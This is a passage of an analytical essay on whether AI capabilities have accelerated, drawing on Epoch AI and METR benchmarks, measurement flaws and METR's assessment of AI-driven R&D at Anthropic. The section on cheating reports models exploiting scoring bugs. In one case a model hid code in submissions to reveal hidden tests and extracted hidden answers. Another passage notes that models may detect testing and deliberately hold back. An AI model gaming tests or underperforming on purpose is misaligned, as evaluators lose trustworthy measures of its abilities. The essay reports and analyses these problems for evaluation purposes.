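A line drawn through past scores nearly always bends somewhere, and a flexible curve can follow every bend even if none reflects a real change in pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted scores they had not yet been fitted to.

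The study used four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and METR's time horizon. For the horizon, the researchers took the logarithm first, so that a straight line means a constant doubling time. They built a third index from several sets of mathematics problems, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a competition exam. The fourth used results from WeirdML V2. To each measure the researchers fitted eight curves:

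| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models and other models each improve at their own constant rate |
| Line with an optional break | The rate changes at one date, if the data justify a break |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
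| Power law | The rate rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The rate rises so fast that capability becomes infinite on a particular date |

For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the scores of later models. They repeated this test, adding one more model to the fitting data each time, until they reached the end of the series. They decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. They also checked whether dropping individual data points changed the curves' ranking.

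Frequent releases can look like fast progress, because a company that publishes every small improvement sets more records than one that combines them into fewer releases. The researchers therefore prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two tracked the best available score day by day. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

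Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across the three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started ahead of the others and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on at least one measure, so the study does not establish a single growth rate or rule out that the rate is still rising.

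WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and the single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have recently trained for. The result is weak evidence either way because the series includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The two-line model's success should also be discounted somewhat, because Epoch AI chose the dividing line after reasoning models had appeared and visibly done well. The smooth curves had no such advantage. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of one another. Developers began to use much more RL and to let models use more computing power on each answer, and models began to write out their intermediate steps. The study can show roughly when progress sped up, but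 it cannot separate these causes.

### Why estimates of the speed-up differ

Epoch AI has published two pairs of growth rates for the ECI, each based on a different way of dividing the same history. In the earlier analysis, which used models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI looked for a date when the rate changed, and the best candidate was 8 April 2024. In September 2026, it instead separated the models by type, as the April study had done.

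| | Split by date | Split by type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
| Ratio | 1.9 | about 2.2 |
| Allows a sudden jump? | No | Yes |

The slower rates differ mainly because the two series start at different points. The earlier analysis includes 2022 and therefore the year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, when the record rose about seven points. The later one starts with GPT-4, which was three points above the line that Epoch AI fitted through it and its successors. Starting with an unusually good model, followed by a year of little progress, lowers the slope, so some of the measured acceleration is a recovery from the slow period after GPT-4.

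The April 2024 date is imprecise. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The method also required the two fitted lines to meet at the break. If scores really jumped in September, the steeper line would have to start earlier to fit the jump. The April date is therefore not good evidence that the speed-up came before reasoning models.

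The speed-up itself is better supported. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, which excludes 1, the value that would mean no change. When Epoch AI redrew its sample of record-setting models 2,000 times, the broken line did better than the single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential in that analysis, but the April study did.

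METR's figures also need some care. People often describe its results as a change from a doubling every seven months to a doubling every four. METR published these doubling times in January 2026, when it introduced its larger set of tasks:

| Models included | Original tasks | Current tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

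The change from seven months to four is the difference between the top left figure, 196 days, and the 131 days in the last column. About half of that fall comes from leaving out models released before 2023. The other half comes from changing the tasks and does not reflect progress. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The doubling time has also shortened on a fixed set of tasks. On the original tasks, it falls from 196 days to 109. This comparison understates the speed-up, because the 196-day figure is an average that includes the recent, faster years. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, one every 131 days by about 7, and one every 89 days by about 17. The 89-day figure is based on few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

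Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the scale is uneven gives another reason to question these rates. The leading models crossed the easy range, from two to 30 minutes, between 2023 and late 2024, so their early doublings may have required less improvement. But growth stayed fast after that. On Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in under 14 months, doubling about every 100 days. With the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, the doubling time is 143 days, which is still shorter than the long-run average.

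Progress at higher reliability is less clear. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the latter about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the whole record, but a single model can improve much less at 80% than at 50%. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who cannot easily check the work.

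The ECI and the time horizon show roughly the same recent rate of improvement. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. The two scales cover many of the same models and both lean towards programming, so this is not independent confirmation, but a large disagreement would have been a reason to distrust one of them.

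### A single jump, a lasting change, or gains on checkable tasks?

Reasoning models may have given scores a single boost, with developers discovering a better way to use their models and the old rate of improvement then resuming from a higher level. The lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 make it possible to check this.

1. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6. The jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.
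2. If the older line had continued to rise at the same rate, it would have reached about 144 by June 2026.
3. The line for reasoning models had by then reached 162, which is 18 points higher.

A single boost would have left the gap at 4.7 points, only about a quarter of the actual 18. The faster rate accounts for the rest. Nobody can know how models without reasoning would have developed after February 2025, where the older line ends, but a single boost could explain the whole gap only if they had sped up a great deal on their own.

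The faster rate could still prove temporary, but so far there is little sign of it fading. Thirteen record-setting models lie close to a straight line over 21 months, and the last of them, Claude Fable 5, is half a point above it. No model beat Fable 5 in the nine weeks after its release, although Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within two points. The record in November 2026 would have been about 165 at the older rate, and the faster line gives 168. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record-setter at that date is about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that range.

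Fable 5.2 gained 11.5 points on Fable 5 in five months, or about 27 points a year, but this is weak evidence of another acceleration. It compares only two models, and their values come from different versions of the index, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new scores arrive. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone can support a more modest explanation, in which capability jumped once with the Mythos models and the rate of improvement stayed the same. He rejects that explanation because of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR studied those from inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

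The most serious doubt is whether the speed-up is general. Epoch AI itself warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and in both a computer can check the answer, which is what large-scale RL needs. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show how far models can go in a field where a program can verify each line of a proof, but they are weak evidence of what models can do in work where even experts disagree about what a good result is.

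METR tried to test such work in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update found continued exponential improvement on some tasks and weaker performance on those that need judgment, according to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

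These findings concern ability at one moment. A model can be bad at judgment and still be improving at it quickly. A claim about acceleration needs scores from several years, and no such series exists for judgment. METR has found that horizons in other fields differ greatly in length but show similar exponential growth, though most of those fields also have answers that a program can score.

Records of real work at OpenAI come closer to an answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own:

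| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter to a third of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. These tasks were jobs that people at OpenAI wanted done, not test items. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

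In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied. The agents did perform below the level METR's chart implies. On a typical METR curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete about three-quarters of three-hour tasks. In October, eight months after a model with that horizon came out, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their three-hour tasks.

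Part of the gap may come from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, who can take five or more times as long as its regular staff. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their own code, three hours of their time could equal two or more working days on METR's scale. That would explain why the levels differ, but not why the 80% horizon grew slowly. Evidence from inside OpenAI suggests that agents are quickly getting better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but are improving more slowly at finishing them reliably.

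## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Inflated test scores make models look more capable than they are, but they exaggerate the rate of improvement only if the inflation grows from year to year. Critics of the tests mostly show that scores are too high. That matters to anyone deciding what to use a model for, but it doesn't by itself show that progress has been slower than measured.

### Leaked answers and training aimed at the test

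Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. This can happen by accident, because developers gather training text from across the internet, where popular benchmarks circulate. Answers have more chances to spread the longer a benchmark has been public, so contamination tends to inflate recent scores more than old ones, which makes progress look faster than it is.

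SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because it asks models to solve 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and the programmers' solutions are public. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that contamination and faults in the test's design had made it a poor measure of the best models' progress, as Baker reported in *Passing tests are not enough* (2026).

A developer can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data included only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, the range where the time horizons of 2025's leading models fell. The topics of those tasks are public, and a developer who trained a model on them, even inadvertently, could lengthen its measured time horizon by more than its general ability had grown. One commenter agreed that the measurements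 are noisy and easy to game, but replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. That evidence supports the long trend well but does little to show that any single model's horizon is accurate.

Contamination cannot explain the solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026. It should also affect the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than any single benchmark. If the answers to one benchmark leak, a model does unusually well on it, but the model's scores on the others limit the effect on its ECI value. This protection fails if developers train towards many of the benchmarks at once. They have done something close to that in programming and mathematics, although much of that training also makes the models better at real work in both fields.

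### Publishing the best of many versions

Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, has no answer key to leak, but a company can improve its rating by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million Arena contests and found that a few companies could do this. Meta tested 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, and the study found none from academic laboratories. Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers could use.

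This inflates ratings even when the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true rating is 1200, and chance variation in the votes gives each copy a measured rating of either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability.

1. A company that enters one copy gets 1200 on average.
2. A company that enters two and publishes the better one gets 1190 only if both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is 1205.
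3. With five copies, all are unlucky only once in 32 times, and the average is above 1209.

Real errors follow a bell curve, so they have no fixed maximum, and entering more copies of a model keeps raising the expected best score. If the typical error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of contests, but it can move a model several places up the ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

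If the versions really differ in quality, choosing the highest-scoring one also finds a better model. Suppose their true ratings typically vary by 20 points, and the measurement error is again 10. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 45 points above the average version, with about 36 of those points coming from a real difference and 9 from luck. Even the 36 points reflect what Arena's voters like, which may not be what other users need.

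Nobody outside Meta and Arena can use the study to work out how much Llama 4 gained, because the researchers did not have the private versions' ratings. Their simulations don't establish the size of the effect either, because one part of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

A training experiment by Singh and colleagues is better evidence that developers can train models specifically for Arena. They trained models with varying shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of requests much like Arena's. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training data, while performance on other tasks improved little. Developers had very unequal access to Arena data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less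 than a third.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models in Arena and had complained that one appeared in too few contests. They disclosed this, and they accept that developers have good reasons to test versions privately. They want Arena to limit the number of private versions and publish every result.

The case is a good reason to distrust small differences in Arena ratings. It barely affects the long record, because neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon uses those ratings, though the ECI includes some scores that developers chose to publish.

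### Cheating on test tasks

An agent can pass a test without doing the work if it finds a bug in the scoring program. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes several cases in which models from different developers exploited such bugs to get impossibly high scores. The models had not misunderstood their instructions, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

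A year later, the problem was large enough to ruin a measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would later have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated these attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The two figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 20 months of progress at the rate METR has measured since 2023.

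Counting a run as a success when the model stole the answer inflates the horizon, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might have solved the task honestly without the fault that let it steal the answer, so counting the run as a failure may push the horizon too low. METR did not consider any of the values reliable.

The choice also affects the apparent pace. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes in August 2025. If, less than 11 months later, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours, the horizon of OpenAI's models doubled about every 194 days, which is no faster than the average since 2019. A mid-range estimate of, say, 30 hours would give a doubling time of about 105 days. Whether these two models alone show an acceleration therefore depends on how cheating is treated.

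METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalizes the scores. When it updated its tasks in January 2026, it also fixed or removed some that were easy to cheat on. These checks make it unlikely that cheating produced the whole trend, especially since the older models could complete only short tasks, which offered few opportunities to cheat. But if newer models cheat more often and hide it better, undetected cheating would make progress look faster than it is.

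### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR can find the limit of a model's ability only with tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few of its tasks. It also has too few very long tasks to measure time horizons above 16 hours reliably. It timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, so recent models' horizons depend heavily on guesses about how long people would need for the rest.

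Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample. If they were unusually fast or slow, every task length based on their times is wrong. But if all the lengths are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. For example, if every task length were twice as long, the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both double, and the ratio between them would not change.

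*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this distinction. METR had treated each human time as exactly known, and the reanalysis allowed for several uncertainties that this left out. An error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

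ErnestScribbler also found that METR may underestimate horizons by leaving out people who gave up on a task or got it wrong. Including these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the times from successful attempts implied.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias. If so, the longest tasks would have taken the people who did the easier tasks even longer than METR's figures show. METR would then have understated the horizons of recent models relative to those of older ones, and progress would have been faster than it reports.

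As models exhaust its existing tasks, METR builds more. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. The harder tasks make it possible to measure the newest models again.

### Passing a test and doing useful work

Programmers who maintain an open-source project want code not only to pass the tests but also to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave other features working. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by AI models and 47 solutions by people that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who or what had written each one.

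The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions this time, so their decisions depend partly on taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests.

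The acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the automatic score, by an estimated 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR used only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. A well-established difference would be a serious problem for the record, because it would mean that the tests were overstating progress as well as ability.

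The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025 and improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. The share of code that maintainers would reject may therefore be much lower for the models of late 2026, but this study cannot show by how much.

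METR has also run trials to test whether AI saves working programmers time. In early 2025 it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The result surprised METR too, because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

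Models can score well on tests and still slow programmers down. On METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. A model can save the maintainer little time on such a task, and the maintainer still has to explain the task to the model and check its output.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time that tasks took:

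| Trial and participants | Change with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw results do not prove that AI saved time. But METR believes the results understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

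*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tested part of this explanation. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. Developers were therefore right, on average, about where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the result. But 12% is still modest, so the true speed-up was large only if the missing tasks were very different from the ones developers submitted, as the two-hour task in that developer's description was.

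METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models materially speed up developers. The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to what programmers gain from AI now. The second trial is also dated, because its developers used tools that came before the Mythos-class models. Both trials still show that a model's test score cannot be converted directly into hours saved.

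### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks score models by their average success rate, which hides how often a model fails at something easy. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the top five models' scores fell from about 97% to 86% when they had to be right every time. All five could answer at least one version of every question within four tries, so they had the ability the questions required but didn't use it consistently.

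The models failed mostly on questions with images. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less on images than on text.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions in a way that makes models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy questions. They included a question only if it seemed absurd for a leading model to get it wrong and at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how often models succeed at easy tasks in general. It does show that a score of 97% is compatible with repeated mistakes that few people would make, and that a rising average may not show whether those mistakes have gone away.

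### Errors that make the record lag

Other errors make the models look less capable than they are. A tester may fail to bring out all of a model's ability. When METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks with two sets of testing software, the horizon was 94 minutes with one and 78 with the other. The difference was far larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. METR also warns in its *Progress Report* that models can usually detect when someone is testing them and may deliberately hold back.

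Testers also limit how much time and computing power a model can use on each task. METR checks whether the limit was high enough, but no ordinary benchmark allows anything close to the effort that OpenAI put into the Navier–Stokes problem. A capability that takes that much effort won't appear in benchmark results until models can show it within the usual limits.

The public record also omits models that developers have not released. When METR studied Anthropic in 2026, the company had three internal models that were better than any public one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Including unreleased models also changed the estimated pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the company's recent acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure was 1.9 and that METR attributed the difference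 to the newer models in its data.

This is weaker evidence of hidden acceleration than it may seem. The interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 1.7. METR also cautioned that the index behind the figure consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves.

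Poor elicitation can even exaggerate progress. If testers get better at bringing out a model's abilities, new models benefit but old scores stay the same. Running old and new models with the same software prevents this, but developers often withdraw old models. When METR changed its tasks and software in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

### Which conclusions survive

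None of these errors is large enough to produce the whole rise in capability. METR's estimate of the horizon grew about 240-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The largest error in ErnestScribbler's analysis was a factor of 2.3. If METR's estimate was too low by that factor for GPT-4 and too high by that factor for Mythos Preview, the horizon still grew about 45-fold.

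The acceleration since 2024 is less certain, but it is probably real for programming and mathematics. The doubling time on METR's original tasks fell by more than 40%, a much bigger change than ErnestScribbler produced by varying the human times. The ECI also sped up, which a fault in METR's tasks cannot explain. The main remaining doubt is that training aimed at the tests and undetected cheating may both have increased over the same period. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was, and nobody has measured how much they contributed.

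Small differences between models are unreliable, because the choice of software or how cheating is handled can reverse them. A benchmark score alone is also not enough to tell how much of a job a model can take over. To find out, an employer would have to try the model on actual work from that job, count the failures and account for the time people spend checking the results.

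## What drives the improvement, and does AI now speed up its own development?

Developers make models more capable mainly by using more computing power ("compute") in training, finding better algorithms and data, giving models more practice through RL, and letting them compute for longer on each answer. People used to do almost all the research behind these improvements. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, concluding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that Anthropic's own use of AI was probably the main reason. The doubling in pace is fairly well supported, but the explanation is harder to check because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence for it.

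### How each input raises capability

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. With more compute, a developer can train a larger network, use more training text, or both, and the model's predictions improve in a regular pattern called a scaling law. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the compute again, so a developer that relied on compute alone would need far more of it every year to keep progress steady.

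Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Researchers express this as "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given score, a developer with the same budget has doubled its effective compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, drew on evidence from AI more widely and put the halving time at about a year.

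These rates allow a rough estimate of how much compute and algorithms each contribute. Suppose a developer quadruples its training compute in a year. With a halving time of eight months, better algorithms multiply the effect by another 2.8, for a total of about 11. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributes 57% of the gain and algorithms 43%. With a halving time of a year, the shares are 67% and 33%. The algorithms share also includes better data, because researchers usually calculate it as whatever compute does not explain.

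Later work has undermined this neat division. It assumes that a better algorithm helps a small model as much as a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the progress has depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the difference in two formulas, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute:

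usual assumption: C = A × T

extreme dependence on scale: C = min(A, T) × T

If A = 100 and T = 50, the usual assumption gives a C of 5,000, and doubling either input doubles C. The second formula gives 50 × 50, or 2,500. Under that formula, doubling A changes nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms, while doubling T raises C to 10,000. The truth is probably somewhere between the two. To the extent that the second formula applies, nobody can say how much of the progress came from each input, and a new idea is worth more to a company with a lot of hardware than to one with little.

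The estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues cover pretraining, so they leave out the inputs that changed most after 2024. Developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) very quickly because they had started with so little. Suppose a developer uses 98 units of compute for pretraining and 2 for RL. Raising RL to 98 units multiplies it by 49 but less than doubles the total. A second 49-fold increase would raise the total from 196 units to 4,900. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore come from expanding RL while it was still a small share of total compute, which developers can do only once.

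Longer reasoning raises capability without changing the model's weights. The model can try several approaches, check its work and correct mistakes, and RL teaches it to use the extra steps well. A developer pays for training once, but the extra reasoning costs money each time the model is used. It is unclear how much RL and longer reasoning have each added, since developers adopted them together and Epoch AI's test of acceleration could not separate their effects.

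### What a company can buy and what it can keep

Anyone with enough money can order or rent chips, so compute gives a company an advantage only while it can outspend its rivals. That is a reason to raise money and place orders early. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (National Law Review).

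Ideas are easier to copy because researchers change employers, companies publish some of their methods, and rivals can learn from a model's answers through distillation. A company that discovers a better method therefore has reason to use it quickly and say little about it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave this reason for censoring METR's report. He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

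A company can more easily keep the research help it gets from its own models, because rivals can use a model only once it is released. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Each could speed up the company's research before it earned any money from customers. This gives a developer a reason to train the next model early even if it does not plan to sell it soon. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, the core of its business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Prospectuses contain many warnings, but this one plainly describes the incentive to develop AI this way.

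### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts Mowshowitz published, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of compute use and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

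| Question | METR's answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster have scores on Anthropic's own capability index risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| How much faster are its models improving on well-specified tasks, on all the evidence? | About twice | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| How much of the present speed-up comes from using AI in research? | About 80% | Large |
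| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No | METR is confident |

The 1.9 figure is a statistical estimate from a single index. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the calculation using other statistical methods, using other benchmarks, and leaving out some models, and nearly every version gave around two. The second figure compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It is a judgment that also draws on the interviews and the unpublished data, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it.

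Compute may still matter to progress even though it has been ruled out as the cause of the acceleration. If a company quadruples its compute every year, the growth contributes to each year's progress but cannot explain why progress became faster. METR found that Anthropic's training compute had kept growing, but not fast enough to account for the change.

The 80% refers to the increase in speed, not to all progress. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and the causes simply add up, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so AI accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's current progress. The company's people, its compute and other existing drivers of progress account for the rest.

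METR credited AI with most of the speed-up, partly because of when it began. The scores started to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR thought they could not explain why it lasted. Researchers described finding promising directions only because they could have Claude try many ideas at once. They mostly used it as an assistant, although METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

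### Doubts about the speed-up and its cause

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. The Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in capability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview gives his interpretation some support. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the company interviewed the people behind the model's gains in April 2026 and credited the gains to human research done without significant help from AI. He thinks they came from learning how to train a larger model usefully.

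Anthropic's account does not contradict METR's 80% figure, which describes October 2026. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to print, rather than on the public scores. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it. Ord's figure falls within the range that METR said would not surprise it.

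Anthropic may also have been catching up, which is easier than leading because ideas leak from one company to another. Its speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says this could reflect catching up, or could mean that rivals had trained their models more closely to the tests. But catching up cannot explain Anthropic's progress after it took the lead, and Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on Epoch AI's index five months after Claude Fable 5 had set the previous one. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but ended up convinced by it.

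METR's summary, republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists reasons the estimate might be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the tasks are easily checked, the baseline may have been slow, or METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. In mathematics, for example, the growth in models' scores has not sped up much, although models now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

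Anthropic's redactions to the roughly 100-page report limit all of this, although METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose which ones relied on redacted material. METR also said that much of this material could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The public can partly check the 1.9 figure but must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

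### Why staff estimates are much higher

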